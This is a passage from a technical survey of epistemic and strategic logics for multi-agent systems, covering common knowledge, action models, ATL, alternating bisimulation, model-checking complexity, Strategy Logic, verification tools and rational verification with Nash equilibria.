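All three children could see mud before their father spoke, but without his announcement they would answer "no" forever. At each of the eight worlds, every child has an alternative in which her own forehead is different, so "no" is always the right answer and rules out no world. In 110, everyone knew that someone was muddy, but a did not know that b knew it, because a considers 010 possible, and in 010, b would consider 000 possible. The announcement helped by making it common knowledge that someone was muddy. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped at all.

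### Public announcements and action models

A public announcement of φ deletes all worlds where φ is false and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In public announcement logic, the box formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ. Every formula with announcements can be translated into one without them, but only if the logic lacks common knowledge. An announcement can also make its own content false. For example, "It is raining and you don't know it" can be true before someone tells you, but it is false afterwards because you then know it is raining.

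Most messages are not public. Action models, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced in the late 1990s, describe events that agents may observe only in part. An action model lists the possible events, gives each a precondition, and has a relation for each agent between the events it cannot tell apart. Updating a Kripke model with an action model produces a new Kripke model:

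- Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which the world w satisfies the precondition of the event e.
- An agent cannot tell (w, e) from (w′, e′) if it cannot tell w from w′ and cannot tell e from e′.
- The basic facts at (w, e) are those at w.

A public announcement is an action model with a single event.

In a less public case, General A may have a plan to attack at dawn. If so, A sends a messenger to tell General B, but the enemy may capture the messenger. The action model has two events. "The message arrives" is possible only if there is a plan, while "nothing arrives" is always possible. Only B can tell these events apart. If the message arrives, B sends a reply, which may also get lost. The update for the reply works the same way with the roles reversed. In the diagram, each line joins two worlds that the named general cannot tell apart.

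```
at the start:    plan --B-- no plan
after message:   arrived --A-- lost --B-- no plan
after reply:     both arrived --B-- reply lost --A-- message lost --B-- no plan
```

If the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. If the reply also arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. Each further message makes the chain one world longer. After n delivered messages, "there is a plan" is still true with "everyone knows that" repeated n times in front of it, but not n + 1 times. The chain always ends in the world without a plan, so the plan never becomes common knowledge.

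### Coordinated attack

Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first distributed problem proved unsolvable. Two divisions on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. In Halpern and Moses's version, the generals still cannot attack even though every messenger happens to get through that night.

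Halpern and Moses prove that if the generals' protocol guarantees that neither ever attacks alone, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Each general's decision depends only on their own local state. So if A attacks at one point, A also attacks at every point that A cannot tell apart from it, and the guarantee means that B attacks at all those points too. Therefore, whenever both are attacking, A knows it, and by the same reasoning so does B. Applying this argument repeatedly shows that both know that both know it, and so on at every level, which is common knowledge.

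Unreliable messages cannot bring this about. Halpern and Moses prove it by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If there are none, B has not heard of any plan. Now suppose that k messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if it did not arrive. So k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. *Common knowledge revisited* states their more general theorem that when communication is not guaranteed, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any communication.

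These results depend on their assumptions. The classic model assumes a very weak network, in which every message in every round may fail. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the model also assumes the generals start without a plan. If they had agreed before separating to attack at dawn, they would not need messengers.

Guaranteed delivery is not enough for common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose that every message arrives either immediately or one second after it is sent, and that the receiver does not know when to expect one. If a message arrives at 12:00:00, the receiver thinks it might have been sent at 11:59:59. If it was, the sender would think it might have arrived immediately, and a receiver who got it at 11:59:59 would think it might have been sent at 11:59:58. The same reasoning can be repeated without end, so however early a time we pick,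 it never becomes common knowledge that the message was sent after that time. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems cannot, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge, since they cannot guarantee exactly simultaneous actions.

Halpern and Moses define states of knowledge that are weaker than common knowledge and that processors can attain by exchanging messages. If a broadcast is sure to reach everyone within ε seconds, it can create ε-common knowledge. Roughly, this means that everyone comes to know the fact within an interval of ε seconds, everyone comes to know within such an interval that this is so, and so on. If delivery is certain but may take arbitrarily long, the group can attain eventual common knowledge, which is defined the same way but with "eventually" in place of the interval. ε-common knowledge is enough for actions that must happen within ε seconds of each other,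 and eventual common knowledge is enough for actions that everyone must take sooner or later. Halpern and Moses also consider when processors may safely act as if a fact were common knowledge although it is not, and require that the processors never encounter anything inconsistent with that assumption.

### Bisimilar models with different distributed knowledge

Common knowledge is bisimulation-invariant because a bisimulation can match a chain of steps one step at a time. Distributed knowledge is not invariant, since two small models can be bisimilar and still differ in what is distributed knowledge.

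Model one has a world u where p is true and a world v where p is false, and neither agent can tell them apart. In model two, agent a holds a secret bit x, agent b holds a secret bit y, and p is true when the bits are equal:

| World | x | y | p | a confuses it with | b confuses it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 0 | true | v1 | v2 |
| u2 | 1 | 1 | true | v2 | v1 |
| v1 | 0 | 1 | false | u1 | u2 |
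| v2 | 1 | 0 | false | u2 | u1 |

The only basic fact is p. At every world of both models, each agent considers exactly one p-world and one world without p possible. The links from u to u1 and u2, and from v to v1 and v2, therefore form a bisimulation. But at u neither agent can rule out v, so they have no distributed knowledge of p. At u1, a can rule out v2 and b can rule out v1, so together they can rule out both worlds without p, which gives them distributed knowledge of p.

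van Ditmarsch and colleagues find this puzzling, because both agents know exactly the same formulas in both models, and it is unclear what they could tell each other. Some researchers respond by evaluating distributed knowledge only in models where no two worlds are bisimilar, which excludes model two. If the worlds come from local states, as here, there is a simpler explanation. The agents can tell each other their bits, but the logic has no symbols for the bits. Adding x and y as basic facts would make the two models no longer bisimilar.

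In verification, partition refinement, which merges bisimilar states to save work, would turn model two into model one. A check of what the agents could learn by pooling their information would then give the wrong answer. Group bisimulation prevents this by labelling each pair of worlds with the exact set of agents that cannot tell them apart, and by matching steps only when their labels are the same. The step from u to v has the label {a, b}, but the steps from u1 to v1 and v2 have the labels {a} and {b}, so neither matches it. Group bisimilar worlds satisfy the same formulas of knowledge, common knowledge and distributed knowledge.

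### A process language with knowledge

*A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems* (Aldini, 2024) attaches a Kripke model to each state of a transition system and provides a process language for describing the agents. An agent can send another agent a formula only if the sender knows it is true. The receiver can then tell worlds where the formula is true from worlds where it is false. An agent can also change a fact privately, and the other agents then lose any knowledge they had of it.

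The logic combines the knowledge operator K with diamond operators for actions, but K cannot be applied to a formula that contains a diamond. Stating that Q's partner must know whether "accept" is possible would therefore require a separate basic fact for that possibility. Bisimilar states must have the same facts, matching steps and matching Kripke models. In image-finite systems, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas, which extends the Hennessy–Milner theorem to the combined logic.

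Aldini tests the language on a simplified game of Cluedo. A dealer hides two of eight cards and gives two to each of three players, who question each other to find the hidden pair. There are 2,520 possible deals. The model satisfies a formula meaning that some player can win and another meaning that play can go on forever without a winner, which is possible because the players choose their questions arbitrarily. For comparison, Aldini also modelled the game in the model checker NuSMV. That version covered only one deal and left out what players infer from watching the others, but still needed about 200 lines and 58 variables.

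The language does not model false beliefs or agents that lie, as Aldini acknowledges. Each of its Kripke models has just one world for each combination of facts, and a message changes the receiver's relation at every world. As a result, after a private message about a fact, even an agent outside the exchange counts as knowing that the receiver knows whether the fact is true. Action models avoid this by making separate copies of a world, one where the message arrived and one where it did not.

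### Agents that store data

Agents that handle orders or invoices can produce infinitely many states, because each new order number creates a new state. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, model each agent's local state as a database. Their specification language combines branching time, knowledge and common knowledge with "for all" and "there exists" over the stored values. Model checking is undecidable in general, because such systems can simulate any Turing machine.

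They look for a finite system that is bisimilar to the infinite one. Their bisimulation compares only which values are equal and which differ, within each state and across each step. Two systems can be bisimilar in this sense and still satisfy different formulas. One of their example systems stores a single number that goes up by one at each step, and another stores a single number that alternates between 1 and 0. The two are bisimilar because the number changes at every step in both, but the formula "once a value is replaced, it never returns" is true only of the first.

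The solution is a condition called uniformity. A system is uniform if, whenever it can make a step, it can also make every step obtained by consistently renaming the data involved while leaving a fixed set of constants unchanged. The counter is not uniform, because it can go from 1 to 2 but not from 1 to 7. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that bisimilar uniform systems satisfy the same formulas if each has enough values available. If, in addition, no state contains more than a fixed number b of different values, a finite system can replace the infinite one. Model checking is then EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

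For purely temporal formulas that never follow a value from one state to another, the bound b is enough without uniformity. The finite system then needs at most b values, plus one for each constant, plus, for each agent, the largest number of parameters that any of its actions takes. With b = 10, three constants and four parameters in total, 17 values are enough to represent infinitely many.

Uniformity suits agents that copy, compare and pass on identifiers, but it excludes many agents that calculate. For example, an agent that accepts the lower of two bids is not uniform unless its database stores the order of the amounts, because renaming the amounts can change which is lower.

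## How is what groups of agents can achieve stated and checked?

The formula EF deal, which means a deal can eventually happen, is true even when the deal depends on every agent's cooperation. Engineers often need a stronger guarantee, for example that two defenders can keep a server safe whatever an attacker does. Stating such a guarantee requires a model that records how each agent's choice affects each step.

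### Concurrent game structures and ATL

In a concurrent game structure, all agents choose an action at the same time, and their joint choice fixes the next state. Suppose a phone and a speaker connect by radio. Until they are paired, each picks channel a or b, and they pair if they pick the same one. Once they are paired, each can start the music or wait.

```
apart:    same channel         --> paired
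          different channels   --> apart
paired:   at least one starts  --> playing
          both wait            --> apart
playing:  any actions          --> playing
```

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in the late 1990s as a language for stating what groups can achieve in such structures. For a group of agents C, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ means that the members of C have strategies that eventually make φ true, whatever the other agents do. A strategy prescribes an action for every history, which is a finite run up to the present. The operators "next", "always" and "until" can also follow ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. If C contains every agent, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means "on some path", and if C is empty, it means "on every path", so ATL includes both path quantifiers of branching-time logic.

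ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. Its extension ATL* also allows combinations such as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩GFφ, which means that C can make φ true infinitely often.

To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F playing, the algorithm searches backwards from the goal, as it did for EF deal, but it adds a state only if the members of C have actions there that lead to a state already found, whatever the other agents choose.

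| Group | Start | First pass adds | Second pass adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and speaker | playing | paired | apart |
| Phone alone | playing | paired | nothing |

Together, the phone and the speaker can get the music playing from any state. The phone alone cannot do so from "apart", because whichever channel it picks, the speaker may pick the other one.

The speaker cannot prevent the music either. For ⟨⟨speaker⟩⟩G¬playing, the algorithm starts with the two states where no music is playing and removes those the speaker cannot hold. It removes "paired", because the phone can start the music there, and then "apart", because the phone may pick the speaker's channel. No state is left. So at "apart", the phone cannot force the music and the speaker cannot rule it out, since neither sees the other's choice in advance. (A phone that picked channels at random would pair sooner or later with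 probability 1, but ATL requires success on every path.)

The backward search also yields strategies, because each member of C can use the action that led the search to add the current state to the set. Every pass except the last adds at least one state, so the search runs in time polynomial in the size of the structure.

### Alternating bisimulation

In a second model, the phone's channel alone determines what happens at "apart". The devices pair if the phone picks a and stay apart if it picks b. Both models have the same states and the same steps between them, so they are bisimilar if we ignore the actions. But the phone can force a pairing only in the second model.

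In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, extended simulation to take account of who controls each step. Requiring their condition in both directions gives alternating bisimulation for a group C. It has a game like the one for ordinary bisimulation. A round starts from a pair of states with the same facts:

1. The challenger picks one of the systems and chooses actions for C there.
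2. The matcher chooses actions for C in the other system.
3. The challenger chooses actions for all the remaining agents in that other system.
4. The matcher chooses actions for the remaining agents in the system where the round began.

Both systems now have a complete joint action, and play continues from the two next states. The challenger wins if their facts ever differ.

The order of the moves matters. In step 2, the matcher in effect claims that C can achieve in the other system whatever its original choice achieves. In step 3, the challenger tests this claim by choosing the remaining agents' actions to defeat it. In step 4, the matcher must show that the same result could have followed C's original choice.

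When C is the phone alone, the challenger starts in the second model and picks channel a for the phone. The matcher picks a channel for the phone in the first model, and the challenger picks the other channel for the speaker, so the devices do not pair. In the second model they pair whatever the speaker does, so the matcher loses. The formula ⟨⟨phone⟩⟩X paired is therefore true in the second model and false in the first. If C is the speaker or both devices together, the matcher can always win, so the two models satisfy the same ATL formulas that do not contain ⟨⟨phone⟩⟩.

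An alternating bisimulation for C preserves every ATL* formula in which C is the only group. The proof is by induction on formulas, as for ordinary bisimulation. Every result of the matcher's reply is linked to a possible result of C's original actions, so if the original actions guarantee φ at the next step, the reply does too. Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020), in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, credit the 1998 paper with the converse too. Alternating bisimulation thus has the Hennessy–Milner property for these formulas, meaning that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same ones.

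Alur and colleagues showed that a fixed-point computation checks the one-way version, alternating simulation, in polynomial time. Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, reduced the time from order (n·m)² to order m², where n is the number of states and m the size of the transition relation. With a thousand states and ten thousand transitions, this reduces the bound from on the order of 100 trillion steps to 100 million. They mention replacing components as an application. Alternating simulation is the relation to check when an engineer wants to replace a specified component with an implementation without restricting its environment.

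### Agents with a limited view

The phone and the speaker always know which state they are in. To model agents that don't, we add the relations of epistemic logic, which link the states an agent cannot tell apart. An agent must have the same actions available in linked states, since otherwise it could use the difference to tell them apart.

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. A situation is the current state for a memoryless agent and the whole history for an agent with perfect recall. An agent with perfect recall cannot tell two histories apart if they are equally long, their states look the same to the agent at every moment, and the agent takes the same actions in both.

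Suppose a robot has to turn left at one junction and right at the next to reach an exit. The junctions look identical, and any other turn leads to a dead end. A memoryless robot makes the same turn at both junctions, so it fails. A robot with perfect recall that starts at the first junction can count its turns and succeed.

The backward search gives the wrong answer for the memoryless robot. It adds the second junction because turning right there leads to the exit, then adds the first junction because turning left there leads to the second. Each choice works at its own junction, but the two together are not a uniform strategy.

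With perfect recall, adding knowledge operators to the mu-calculus is not enough to express every claim about uniform strategies. Dima, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) note in *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus* that the mu-calculus can express all of ATL when agents see everything. They then add the operators K_a and show that no formula of the extended logic expresses the claim that Alice has a uniform strategy to reach p eventually. Any formula that is true in all the models where Alice has such a strategy is also true in a model where she can reach p only by a strategy that is not uniform.

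### Three meanings of "the group can"

If you face a locked safe without knowing the code, some sequence of key presses will open it, but you don't know which. Whether you "can" open the safe depends on what we mean. Logicians distinguish three readings of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, all of which require uniform strategies:

- **Objective:** the strategies succeed from the actual situation.
- **Subjective:** the same strategies succeed from every situation that at least one member of C considers possible.
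- **Common knowledge:** the same strategies succeed from every situation that counts for common knowledge in C, however long the chain of doubts that leads to it.

You can open the safe under the objective reading but not under the subjective one. When indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, the subjective and common-knowledge readings coincide for a single agent and can differ only for a group of two or more.

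Belardinelli and colleagues give an example of two agents who want to meet. It is 3pm Greenwich Mean Time. Agent 1 knows the season but not whether the city is Paris or London, and can go to the meeting point now or wait an hour. Agent 2 knows the city but not whether it is winter or summer, and can go at 3pm or 4pm local time. The model has three situations:

| Situation | Local time now | Choices that succeed | Objective | Subjective | Common knowledge |
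|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, winter | 4pm | go now, 4pm | true | true | false |
| London, winter | 3pm | go now, 3pm; or wait, 4pm | true | false | false |
| London, summer | 4pm | go now, 4pm | true | true | false |

The last three columns show whether "they can meet", or ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X met, is true. Objectively, it is true in every situation, because each has some pair of choices that succeeds.

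In Paris in winter, agent 1 also considers London in winter possible, while agent 2 is certain of the situation. A strategy therefore has to work in both winter situations. Agent 1 must make the same choice in both, so it has to go now, the only choice that works in Paris. Agent 2 can tell the cities apart, so it can go at 4pm in Paris and 3pm in London. These choices work in both situations, so the claim is subjectively true.

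In London in summer, agent 2 is the uncertain one and has to make the same choice in both seasons. Going at 4pm works if agent 1 goes now in summer and waits in winter, so the claim is again subjectively true.

In the actual situation, London in winter, the agents are unsure about different things. Agent 1 considers Paris possible and so must go now, while agent 2 considers summer possible and so must go at 4pm. These choices fail because agent 1 arrives at 3pm and agent 2 an hour later, so the claim is subjectively false. The two doubts also link all three situations in a chain. Under the common-knowledge reading, a strategy would therefore have to work in all three, but no strategy does.

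Belardinelli and colleagues question whether the subjective reading is strong enough for agents who must coordinate. In Paris in winter, the successful strategy relies on agent 2 going at 3pm if the city is London. But in London, agent 2 would consider summer possible, and going at 3pm fails in summer, so agent 1 has no good reason to expect agent 2 to follow the strategy there. The common-knowledge reading excludes such cases, but it does not guarantee coordination, since several strategies may work and the agents have to settle on the same one.

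This reading also makes common knowledge a special case of ability. The formula φUφ means that φ is true now, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φUφ) means that φ is common knowledge in C.

### A bisimulation game with four players

For agents with perfect recall, Belardinelli and colleagues define a bisimulation between histories. The common-knowledge neighbourhood of a history contains every history connected to it by a chain of indistinguishable pairs, as with the three situations of the meeting. The bisimulation requires every uniform strategy of C over a neighbourhood in one system to have a counterpart with matching outcomes over the linked neighbourhood in the other. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas about C under all three readings.

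Systems that satisfy the same formulas are guaranteed to be bisimilar only under the common-knowledge reading. For the other two readings, Belardinelli and colleagues give a counterexample, a pair of systems that satisfy the same formulas about a group of two agents but are not bisimilar.

Even for common knowledge, the usual proof does not work. It turns the challenger's win into a separating formula, so it needs a game in which one side or the other can always force a win. The ordinary bisimulation game meets this condition because both players see everything. Under imperfect information, a player who chooses a strategy for C must not see the exact history, or they could assign different actions to histories that C's members cannot tell apart. But a player who matches the outcomes must see the exact history. Restricting everyone's view does not help, because when choices are hidden, sometimes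 neither side can force a win, as with the phone and the speaker.

The solution is to divide each side's work between two players. We can call them a planner, who sees only the current pair of neighbourhoods and the strategies chosen for C, and a scout, who sees everything. A round has four steps:

1. The challenger's planner picks one system and a uniform strategy for C's next actions across the current neighbourhood.
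2. The matcher's planner answers with a uniform strategy across the current neighbourhood of the other system.
3. The challenger's scout picks any history in that other neighbourhood, and the matcher's scout answers with a history in the neighbourhood where the round began. The two must have the same facts.
4. The challenger's scout extends the history it picked by a step that fits C's strategy, and the matcher's scout extends the other history in the same way. Play continues from the extended histories.

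The challenger's side wins if the facts ever differ, and the matcher's side wins if play goes on forever. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the matcher's side can always win if the systems are bisimilar, and that the challenger's side can always win if they are not. The planners' limited view does not put them at a disadvantage, because the challenger's scout may move to any history in the neighbourhood. A plan that is good at one position is therefore good at every position that looks the same to the planner.

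To translate the challenger's win into a formula, Belardinelli and colleagues need one more operator, Y ("yesterday"), where Yφ means that φ was true one step ago. In the meeting example, suppose "Paris" is a basic fact. Under the common-knowledge reading, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X(Y Paris → met) means that the agents have a strategy that succeeds in every state of the neighbourhood where the city is Paris. This formula is true, since agent 1 can go now in winter and agent 2 can go at 4pm in Paris. The formula Paris → ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X met is false in Paris, because ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X met requires a strategy that also works in London.

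The separating formula must require one strategy for the whole neighbourhood but different conditions for its parts. ATL requires a temporal operator directly after ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩, so the formula can mention present facts only by moving one step ahead and looking back with "yesterday". ATL* can express the condition directly, as ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩(Paris → X met). Belardinelli and colleagues believe that ATL* may not need "yesterday", but they leave this open.

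No algorithm can decide this kind of bisimilarity for all pairs of finite systems. The proof turns any Turing machine into a game in which two agents can avoid an error state exactly when the machine never halts on an empty tape. Each run of the game follows one tape cell or the border between two cells. Because the agents cannot always tell these runs apart, a uniform strategy has to keep neighbouring cells consistent, and so it simulates the whole machine. A second, fixed game has exactly one strategy that avoids its error state. The two games are bisimilar exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that decided bisimilarity would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An engineer can still construct a bisimulation for a particular pair of systems and use it to transfer results between them.

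### What model checking costs

Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved that model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall. If the agents have no memory, the problem is decidable, because a finite system has only finitely many memoryless strategies.

The cost also depends on how the engineer describes the system. Since n yes-or-no variables can define 2ⁿ states, an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states may be exponential in the length of a succinct description in terms of variables. The table gives costs for systems with every state listed and for succinct descriptions:

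| What agents see and remember | Logic | All states listed | Succinct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | ATL | polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| Everything, with perfect recall | ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | at least as hard |
| Limited view, no memory | ATL | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Limited view, no memory | ATL* | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Limited view, perfect recall | ATL or ATL* | undecidable | undecidable |

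EXP and 2EXPTIME stand for exponential and doubly exponential time. Δ₂ᴾ means polynomial time with an oracle that decides whether there is a guess, such as a uniform strategy, that passes a polynomial-time check. For P^NEXP, the oracle's check may take exponential time.

The P^NEXP results come from *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, an October 2026 preprint by He, Mittelmann and colleagues. Their algorithm writes out all the states and evaluates the formula from the inside out. For each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, it queries the oracle at every state to determine whether a suitable uniform strategy exists. The preprint corrects a 2015 paper by Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su, which placed the problem in NEXP, the class of problems solvable with a single guess and an exponential-time check.

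According to He and colleagues, both halves of the 2015 proof fail. The lower-bound proof used formulas of the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ under the objective reading, which are only PSPACE-complete to check. The upper-bound proof used an algorithm that alternates many times between "some choice" and "every choice", which goes beyond a single guess. The corrected class contains NEXP and is probably larger. He and colleagues acknowledge using the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to help with their own proofs.

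The choice of reading can also change how hard a claim is to check. Under the objective reading, a tool can check whether two agents can meet at the next step by searching the joint actions at one state. Under the subjective reading, it has to find one strategy that works at every state the agents consider possible. Checking even such one-step claims is then P^NEXP-complete for succinct systems.

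### Strategy Logic

ATL formulas do not name strategies, so they cannot require two agents to use the same one or compare one strategy with another. Strategy Logic adds variables for strategies. In the version that He and colleagues study, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x", x means "for every strategy x", and (a, x) means "agent a uses x". At "apart" in the first phone model, this formula is true:

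x(phone, x)(speaker, x)X paired

For every strategy x, if both devices use x, they pick the same channel and pair. Strategy Logic can also express that a Nash equilibrium exists, meaning a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

This expressive power makes model checking harder. For agents who see everything and have perfect recall, no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the time it takes. The one-goal fragment, which restricts how formulas combine strategies and goals, has the same model-checking complexity as ATL*. For memoryless agents with a limited view, model checking Strategy Logic with knowledge operators is PSPACE-complete when all states are listed. For succinct descriptions, He and colleagues prove that it is complete for AEXP(poly), exponential time with polynomially many alternations between "some choice" and "every choice".

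### What the tools can handle

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems that supports ATL with uniform memoryless strategies. Its extension MCMAS-SLK checks Strategy Logic with knowledge, and another extension, MCMAS-SL[1G], checks the one-goal fragment of Strategy Logic. VITAMIN, a newer framework by Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone, is modular so that developers can add further logics and kinds of models.

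Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) built ATL\*AS, the first tool made for full ATL\*. It is for agents who see everything. The tool turns the temporal goal into an automaton that tracks progress along a path, combines the automaton with the game structure, and solves the resulting game between C and the other agents. To save space, it stores sets of states as compressed yes-or-no functions rather than lists.

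Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their tool with MCMAS-SL[1G] on a scheduler for processes competing for one resource. The formula requires each process to have a strategy that ensures it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s (17 hours) |

At six processes, ATL\*AS is about 2,800 times faster than the other tool. Part of the advantage comes from its simpler logic, ATL\*, which can express less than the one-goal fragment. Both tools were timed on models with at most a few hundred states.

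Models whose runs always end are much easier to check because they need only simpler automata. On a model of a counter, the finite-run version of ATL\*AS handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half, while a variant that lists states individually needed over 27 hours for almost 500,000. The length of the formula can limit checking more than the number of states does. On a model with about a thousand states, the tool could check a chain of 18 nested "eventually" conditions, but at 19 every program it uses to build automata ran out of resources.

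Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. Checking what the attacker could achieve took less than an hour, even with over a million states. They then searched for the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee that a server does not stay compromised. This budget ranged from 10 to 14 units, depending on the rule that turns warning signs into levels of suspicion.

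Real defenders would not see everything the attacker does. Model checking with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable, so the model approximates the defenders' limited view by restricting their actions according to the level of suspicion. But the choice among the permitted actions can still depend on the attacker's actual position, so defenders who had to rely on their own observations might need a larger budget than the tool reports.

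## Can an agent be replaced by an equivalent one when agents pursue their own goals?

An ATL formula allows the agents outside the group to do anything. Engineers often know more, because each agent has a goal and presumably won't act against it. Rational verification checks which temporal formulas hold on the runs that can occur when every agent pursues its own goal. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) recommends it for checking a controller whose environment consists of rational agents, which may be robots or human users.

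### Rational verification

The usual model is a concurrent game structure in which each agent has a temporal formula as its goal. An agent either achieves its goal on a run or fails, and has no other preferences. Once every agent has a strategy, the strategies determine a single run. They form a Nash equilibrium if no agent that fails on this run could achieve its goal by changing only its own strategy.

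Suppose the phone and the speaker from the previous section both want the music to play eventually. Ordinary model checking finds runs without music, because the devices can pick different channels forever. None of these runs comes from a Nash equilibrium, because the speaker's strategy fixes its channel at every step, and the phone could switch to a strategy that picks the same channel and then starts the music. "F playing" therefore holds on every equilibrium run. However, this argument doesn't explain how the phone would find out which channel the speaker is going to pick.

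An engineer can ask whether an equilibrium exists, whether a formula holds on some equilibrium run, and whether it holds on every one. Goals are usually formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), the temporal logic of paths from the first section. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is then 2EXPTIME-complete, even for two agents, according to *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020). With more than two agents and imperfect information, it is undecidable. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) covers a simpler fragment, GR(1), whose formulas mean that if certain conditions recur forever, certain others do too. In several settings, using GR(1) lowers the complexity to polynomial space or even polynomial time.

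### Two bisimilar games with different equilibria

Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018) show in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* that one system can have an equilibrium when another has none, even if the two systems are bisimilar and their agents have the same goals.

Their example has three players. Player 1 wants p to hold eventually, player 2 wants q to hold eventually, and player 3 wants neither ever to hold. At each step, players 1 and 2 each pick the letter a or b. Player 3 also picks a letter and chooses whether to face player 1 or player 2.

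```
s0:          1 and 2 pick the same letter    --> s4
             only 1 picks b                  --> s1
             only 2 picks b                  --> s1′
s1 and s1′:  3 faces 1, their letters differ --> s2  (p holds)
             3 faces 2, their letters differ --> s3  (q holds)
             3 and the faced player match    --> s4
s2, s3, s4:  any actions                     --> same state
```

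At s1 and s1′, only the player that player 3 faces has a chance of success. Player 3 therefore punishes player 1 by facing player 2, and punishes player 2 by facing player 1.

This game has an equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 both start with a, so the game goes to s4 and stays there. Player 3 achieves its goal, and its strategy deters the other two from deviating:

- If player 1 starts with b instead, the game reaches s1. There player 3 faces player 2, so p can never hold.
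- If player 2 starts with b instead, the game reaches s1′. There player 3 faces player 1, so q can never hold.

Since s1 and s1′ have the same facts and the same steps, a verification tool may merge them. In the merged game, s1 follows whenever players 1 and 2 start with different letters. The two games are bisimilar, but player 3 can no longer use its punishing strategy, which prescribed one action after "s0, s1" and another after "s0, s1′". Both deviations now produce the history "s0, s1", for which a strategy can prescribe only one action. If player 3 faces player 2 there, it deters player 1 but gives player 2 a chance. Facing player 1 has the opposite effect.

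To see that the merged game has no equilibrium at all, we go through the possible runs:

- **The run ends in s2 or s3.** Player 3 fails, but it could have matched the letter of the player that succeeded.
- **The run passes through s1 and ends in s4.** The player that player 3 faced could have picked the other letter.
- **The run goes straight from s0 to s4.** Player 3's strategy still prescribes whom to face at s1 and with which letter. The player it would face there can change its first letter to reach s1, and then pick the letter that differs from player 3's.

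In each case, some player could have achieved its goal by deviating.

A tool that merges the two states can therefore give a wrong answer. The claim "p eventually holds on every equilibrium run" is false in the original game, where the equilibrium run goes straight to s4. In the merged game, it is true only because there are no equilibrium runs.

All strategies here are deterministic. If the players could randomise and each tried to maximise its chance of success, the merged game would have an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, because two steps decide its outcome. But the games would still differ. The original game has an equilibrium in which it is certain that neither p nor q will ever hold. The merged game does not, because any player that player 3 might face at s1 could give itself some chance of success.

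### Why bisimulation misses the difference

Bisimulation compares only the futures of states, and s1 and s1′ have identical futures. They differ only in how the game reached them, which player 3 uses to tell who deviated. The conventional definition of a strategy allows this because an agent's action can depend on the exact sequence of states so far, even when sequences differ only in which bisimilar states they contain.

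ATL* formulas are nevertheless bisimulation-invariant under the same definition of a strategy. A group in such a formula must enforce only one temporal condition. But in an equilibrium, player 3's strategy must prevent p if player 1 deviates and q if player 2 deviates, even though no basic fact records which player deviated.

Strategy Logic can express this requirement because its formulas can refer to the same strategy more than once. The formula for "an equilibrium exists" is true when there are strategies x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that, for each player i, if some replacement for xᵢ achieves i's goal against the other two, then xᵢ does too. The same x₃ has to work against every replacement for x₁ and every replacement for x₂. This formula is true in the original game and false in the merged one, so Strategy Logic with conventional strategies is not bisimulation-invariant.

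### Three ways to restore invariance

Gutierrez and colleagues propose three other definitions of a strategy, each of which makes equilibria bisimulation-invariant. The definitions differ in what an agent can observe, and so in whether the example has an equilibrium:

| A strategy may depend on | Original game | Merged game |
|---|---|---|
| the states so far (conventional) | equilibrium | none |
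| all agents' actions so far | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| the facts true at each state so far | none | none |
| the states so far, with bisimilar ones treated alike | none | none |

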